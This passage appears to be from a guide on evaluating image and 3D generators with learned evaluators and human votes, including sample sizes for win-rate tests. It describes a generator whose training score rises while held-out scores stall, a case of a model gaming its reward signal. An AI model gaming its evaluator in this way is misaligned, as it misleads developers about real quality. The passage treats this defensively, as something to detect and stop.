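Developers should also collect human votes when they add a new style or asset type, and the sample should contain only the new material. If few prompts ask for illustrations, a drift toward photorealism hardly shows in an average over all prompts. A developer moving from images to 3D assets should treat the evaluator as untested, however accurate it is on images.

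If the training score keeps rising while a held-out score stays flat or falls, the developer should pause training and have people compare the latest copy of the generator with the last one from when both scores were rising. If people see no difference, the earlier copy is safer because it has drifted less. A rise in both scores doesn't prove that the generator has improved, as the HPSv2 run on FLUX.1-dev showed, so one of the held-out tests should check prompt following.

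The last case is a small gap between two candidates. If people prefer one of them 60% of the time, about 190 independent votes give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The same chance takes about 780 votes if the preference is 55%, and about 4,900 if it is 52%. Those 4,900 votes would cost around $100 at the two cents per judgment that Zhang and colleagues paid for 3DGen-Bench, plus the cost of recruiting and checking raters. If 1,000 votes split evenly, the true win rate is probably within about 3 points of 50%, and the developer can choose the candidate that is cheaper to run.
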